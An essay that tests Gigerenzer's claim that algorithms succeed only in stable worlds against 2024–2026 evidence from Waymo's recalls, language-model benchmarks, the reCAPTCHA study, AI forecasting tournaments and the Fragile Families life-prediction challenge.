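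Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed, and Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo's only remedy at the end of November was still to keep its cars off freeways.

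### Is city traffic a stable world?

Gigerenzer's critics can point out that Waymo's cars drive among jaywalkers, cyclists and distracted drivers, on streets that nobody altered for them. He counted this kind of human behavior as unstable. If the cars couldn't handle it, they should have had more crashes with pedestrians and at intersections than human drivers do, but they had far fewer.

His defenders can reply that Waymo supplied the stability itself by mapping the streets first, choosing where to operate and keeping staff on call. Reimer says "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes." The failures also look much like what one would expect from the stable-world principle. The cars did well on ordinary days and badly when a lane closed, a road flooded or the power failed. Even the backup depended on stability in the power cut, because Waymo had enough staff only if few cars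 needed help at once.

This reply is more convincing about roads than about the people on them. A map shows where a curb is, but not whether a pedestrian will step off it. Limiting the service to certain cities avoids snow, but the cars still encounter cyclists. Remote staff can advise on whether a stopped car should pass a bus, but they can't answer quickly enough to help it brake for a child.

A better defense is that traffic was a more stable world than Gigerenzer thought. Nobody can say what a particular pedestrian will do, but pedestrians surprise drivers in a fairly limited number of ways, which keep recurring. Waymo notes that at its scale, people regularly appear suddenly from behind parked cars and drivers regularly run red lights. Its engineers therefore have plenty of data on surprises. On this view, the principle is right and Gigerenzer merely misapplied it to driving. But if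 nobody can tell that a situation is stable until an algorithm has succeeded in it, the principle is not much use for forecasting.

Waymo may also do better than human drivers mostly because its cars don't get distracted. Performative Bafflement argues that the median driver, who texts and eats at the wheel, is not hard to beat. That is a fair point against Gigerenzer's forecast, but it also weakens the case that the cars understand people better than people do. A car that never gets drunk, tired or distracted could have fewer crashes even if it were worse than an alert human at reading a cyclist's intentions.

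The cars' very good record on surface streets poorly predicted how they would behave around freeway construction. Gigerenzer's warning about testing an algorithm on one population and using it on another applies here. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, so without a human rate for comparison, the eleven freeway incidents don't show whether people handle change better, either.

China has come closest to rebuilding roads as Gigerenzer described. In Beijing's Yizhuang district, the authorities equipped intersections with sensors that send data to self-driving cars, and in 2024 the central government selected 20 pilots for similar systems elsewhere. Human drivers still use these roads. Waymo's American service grew without such equipment, so large-scale Level 4 driving doesn't require it. Gigerenzer imagined highways closed to human drivers, but California banned robotaxis in November 2026.

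### The verdict on the four claims

Gigerenzer's forecast that Level 5 cars will not come has held so far. IIHS wrote in July 2026 that no Level 5 car exists, and Waymo's service is further from driving everywhere than it was in October because it has pulled back from freeways. However, four years is too short a time to support the claim that Level 5 cars will never come.

Gigerenzer correctly predicted that Level 4 cars would spread in restricted areas. Waymo has grown from a small service to one that provides more than half a million rides a week, all within approved areas, and Baidu has built a large service in China.

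Gigerenzer's forecast that Level 4 will require rebuilt roads and restrictions on human drivers has been wrong so far. The largest American service runs on ordinary streets among ordinary drivers. He hedged his prediction of a ban on human drivers with "may eventually," but he hardly hedged his claim that people would need to become more predictable.

Gigerenzer's claim that unpredictable people are the obstacle looks mostly wrong for the cities where Waymo drives. Closed lanes, floods and dead traffic lights have troubled its cars more visibly than unpredictable pedestrians have. Human behavior has still played a part, since the cars have also had trouble with officers directing traffic, and the school-bus fault began with a prediction of what others would do. His claim that more computing power will not remove the obstacle remains untested. Waymo changed its software, data and hardware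 together, and its published crash rates combine all versions, so the rates don't isolate any effect of computing power.

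## Language models and forecasting as tests of the principle

Gigerenzer published his book a few months before ChatGPT made large language models famous. These models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They are a broader test of the stable-world principle than robotaxis because people use them for a wide range of purposes, including many tasks that are not well defined.

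### What Gigerenzer says about language models

Gigerenzer's view of language models has hardly changed. In 2023 he described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "basically counting what passages of words follow other passages". In an interview that year with Lewis (2023), *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, he said that networks can paint and construct text but are "still calculating machines" and don't understand text as people do. In August 2025 he called ChatGPT "a statistical machine" in LMU's *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors from paint bombs* (2025). In April 2026 he discussed the limits of language models "in an unstable world" with Nahai (2026) in *Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction*.

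He concludes that a neural network will never become a superintelligence because it is an elaborate regression. He told Fractal that more computing power makes algorithms "faster but not smarter" because it doesn't generate intuition or common sense. He told LMU that stories about superintelligence distract people from the real danger, the billionaires who control AI. His example was Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, whose answers contradicted Musk's claim of a genocide of white people in South Africa and then supported it a day later.

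The argument that language models depend on a stable world is stronger than the slogans used to make it. A language model is a fitted function. Training adjusts its parameters until it assigns high probability to the words that actually came next, so everything it learns this way comes from existing text. If the world then changes, the old patterns may be wrong, but the model will still produce fluent sentences, so the reader gets no warning. More computing power can fit the old patterns better without showing which of them will soon stop holding.

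"Never" doesn't follow from "regression", because describing how engineers fit a function doesn't settle what the function can compute. A model that has to predict the last line of a long sum will do better if it can add, and counting past occurrences won't help if the sum has never appeared in print. A larger network can also represent functions that a smaller one can't, whereas Gigerenzer assumes that size changes only speed when he uses the image of a car with millions of horsepower. This doesn't prove that models understand anything, but the principle is about how well algorithms perform, which people can measure without settling what understanding is.

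### Mathematics and chess

Mathematics is as stable as chess, since a valid proof stays valid, so the principle predicts that AI will succeed there. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Gigerenzer could accept this without revising anything he has said about stable worlds.

A proof that eluded mathematicians for over 160 years is much harder to reconcile with "faster but not smarter". Gigerenzer likes to point out that Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by calculating quickly and not by imitating how masters think. That description fits the proof poorly, because there are far too many possible steps to try them all. A person or program has to guess which ideas are promising, and in a mathematician we would call that intuition.

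### Conversation, common sense, captchas and long tasks

Open-ended conversation has no fixed rules. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then decide which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. The task involves unpredictable human behavior, though five minutes of small talk is not a deep test of understanding.

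In the book, Gigerenzer defines common sense as shared knowledge about people and the physical world that "requires only limited experience". By 2023, language models had approached human scores on some tests of this knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 95.3% on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the sensible ending to an everyday scene, compared with about 95.6% for people. On WinoGrande, which tests what an ambiguous word refers to, GPT-4 scored 87.5% and people about 94%. Both tests are multiple-choice, and a model may have seen similar questions in training. Gigerenzer is still right that people need only limited experience, because a child acquires common sense from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs.

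In 2023 Gigerenzer asked why AI could beat the best chess players "but still struggle with human-created captchas", the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. A year later Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), solved 100% of Google's image puzzles with an image-recognition network, where earlier attempts had managed 68 to 71%. The network needed about as many puzzles as a person did to gain access. This result counts against his example, although designers can always invent new captchas, which makes the task less stable than recognizing a fixed set of pictures.

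Software is a mixed case. Programming languages have strict rules, but what a project's owners want from a change often doesn't. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in the company's own comparison, so a maintainer would accept much of its work but still reject much of it.

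Gigerenzer's best evidence among these tasks comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met Epoch's standard for its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

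The models' difficulty with key findings is close to what Gigerenzer would have predicted, because he told Lewis that the human mind deals with uncertainty by identifying "the one or two important cues". But Epoch held the models to the high standard of skilled employees, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. A gap in 2026 is also weak evidence that the gap will be permanent.

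### Forecasting real events

Forecasting is the most direct test of the principle because Gigerenzer himself gives it as an example of uncertainty. The book mentions "forecasting an election", and he told Behavioral Scientist that algorithms are not good "when you have to predict the future". The firmest version of the claim, in Fractal, is that there is "no evidence" that complex models do any better under uncertainty than simple rules.

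The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, in which models estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet. As Epoch AI notes, the models can't have seen the answers in training. When models are tested on past events, a web search can reveal the outcome to them. *AI forecasting in 2026* raises this concern about an earlier result in which an AI matched expert forecasters.

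ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in late 2025 GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, scored 0.081. The general public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd on the leaderboard, from second a year earlier.

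The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events. On questions generated from databases, where looking up past rates helps more, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that requires at least 225 resolved questions.

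Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are being measured against human performance at that one time. The Institute concedes that its statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for fall 2026.

Another weakness of the market questions, this one in Gigerenzer's favor, is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11, 442 had scored worse than that price, and none had beaten it by more than chance would explain. Copying the price is a simple rule, and Gigerenzer counts imitation among the heuristics that help people under uncertainty. The rule works only because other people, and by now other programs,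 have worked out their own forecasts, but so far neither the complex systems nor the superforecasters have clearly beaten it.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids both problems. Each season it hires ten professional forecasters (Pros), hides their predictions from the bots, and compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Roughly, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means 1% less. The table draws on Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

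| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The samples are small. In spring 2026 the bots answered 297 scored questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer season, down from nine in the spring.

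On August 20, 2026, a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest between bots and humans, and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026) reports this with some embarrassment in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He had also doubted that they could produce ideas near the frontier of human knowledge, but their success with open mathematical problems changed his mind. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't neutral, but the leaderboard is public.

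Gigerenzer can still defend his principle in several ways. Most of these questions look only a few months ahead, when the likeliest outcome is often that little changes. Metaculus reminds its own bots in their instructions that "the world changes slowly most of the time" and that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This builds a human rule of thumb into a machine, much as Gigerenzer recommends. Cassi's system searches for information and filters it for recency, so it doesn't rely only on patterns in old text. Nobody yet knows how well AI handles more unusual questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists these conditional forecasts as an open problem, while concluding that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasts.

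These are reasons for caution about how far the result extends, but it is still evidence against the claim that no complex models have been shown to do well under uncertainty. The notes for El Podcast list "why prediction doesn't improve much" among the topics of Gigerenzer's 2025 interview. Over the following year, the bots nearly closed a twenty-point gap. Most people are not superforecasters, and the models overtook the general public well before they drew level with the experts.

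### Predicting individual lives

Algorithms have done much worse at predicting what will happen to a particular person. Gigerenzer cites the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams data on about 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship.

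The organizers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They barely beat a simple model with four variables: the mother's education, marital status and race or ethnicity, and one measurement from age nine that was closely related to the outcome.

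This is strong evidence for simple models but odd evidence for the stable-world principle. The organizers tested the entries on a random part of the same group of families, over the same years. By Gigerenzer's definition this is out-of-sample prediction, which he says "creates a small world". The complex models failed even there, so a change in the world between training and testing can't explain their failure. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and concluded that such outcomes should be hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Surveys miss some of what shapes a life, either because it happens after the last survey or because no question covers it.

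More data does help with some outcomes. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a network similar to a language model on Danish records of people's health, jobs, income and addresses. It was clearly better than existing methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Death is easier to predict than a teenager's grades, because illness often leaves a long trail of records. The four years also ended in December 2019, just before the pandemic, so the study didn't test how well the model would predict deaths during a shock. For individual lives, then, Gigerenzer's skepticism has held up well, though missing information seems to explain the poor predictions at least as well as instability does.

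### Is "stable" defined after the fact?

As with city traffic, the worry is that a task counts as stable only once AI has mastered it, which would make the principle impossible to refute. Gigerenzer gave critics some reason to suspect this in 2023, when he listed the quiz show Jeopardy! beside chess and Go as a "well-defined, stable" game, although its questions can be about nearly anything. But he has a reason for calling it stable that doesn't depend on AI's success. He points out, as Publishers Weekly mentions in its review of the book, that IBM's program Watson won an altered version of the show that left out certain kinds of questions.

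Translation is harder to reconcile with the principle. The notes for El Podcast list it with chess as a place "where AI actually works". In the book, Gigerenzer wrote that "without understanding, even a good translation system remains an idiot savant", so he had already accepted that a machine could translate well, and the later list needn't mean he changed his mind. But translation has nothing like the fixed rules of chess, because people coin words, make jokes and mean more than they say. If translation still counts as stable, it is hard to see why conversation shouldn't, and then the principle would have had little bearing on language models.

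The objection doesn't apply to every task. Gigerenzer classed elections, hiring, flu, reoffending and the futures of families at risk as uncertain before the latest results came in, so results on those tasks can count against the principle. It has held up better on families than on public events.

A more general reply would be to measure stability without looking at who wins. One could train a plain statistical model on past years and compare its out-of-sample error for those years with its error on the following year. If the out-of-sample error is 10%, an error of 11% the next year would mean the world had changed little, while 25% would mean it had changed a lot. One could then rank many tasks by stability and check whether complex algorithms lose their advantage over simple rules and over people as the tasks get less stable. The measure would miss a task that has been stable for decades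 and is about to change sharply, but it would at least be fixed before the algorithms are compared with simple rules and people.

Researchers have done parts of this. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested standard machine-learning models on 32 datasets from fields such as healthcare, finance and weather, and found that the models' quality declined over time in 91% of cases. They didn't test whether people or simple rules would have declined less. Sherden's comparison of economists with simple rules did sort quantities by volatility. The simple rules beat the economists on the volatile quantities, which supports Gigerenzer, but the comparison covered human experts rather than AI. No study seems to have both sorted quantities by volatility and compared modern AI with people or simple rules.

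The forecasting tournaments could probably supply the data. Someone would have to separate the questions where the status quo held from those where it changed, then compare the bots with the Pros on each group. So far, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute have broken down their published scores by question type instead.
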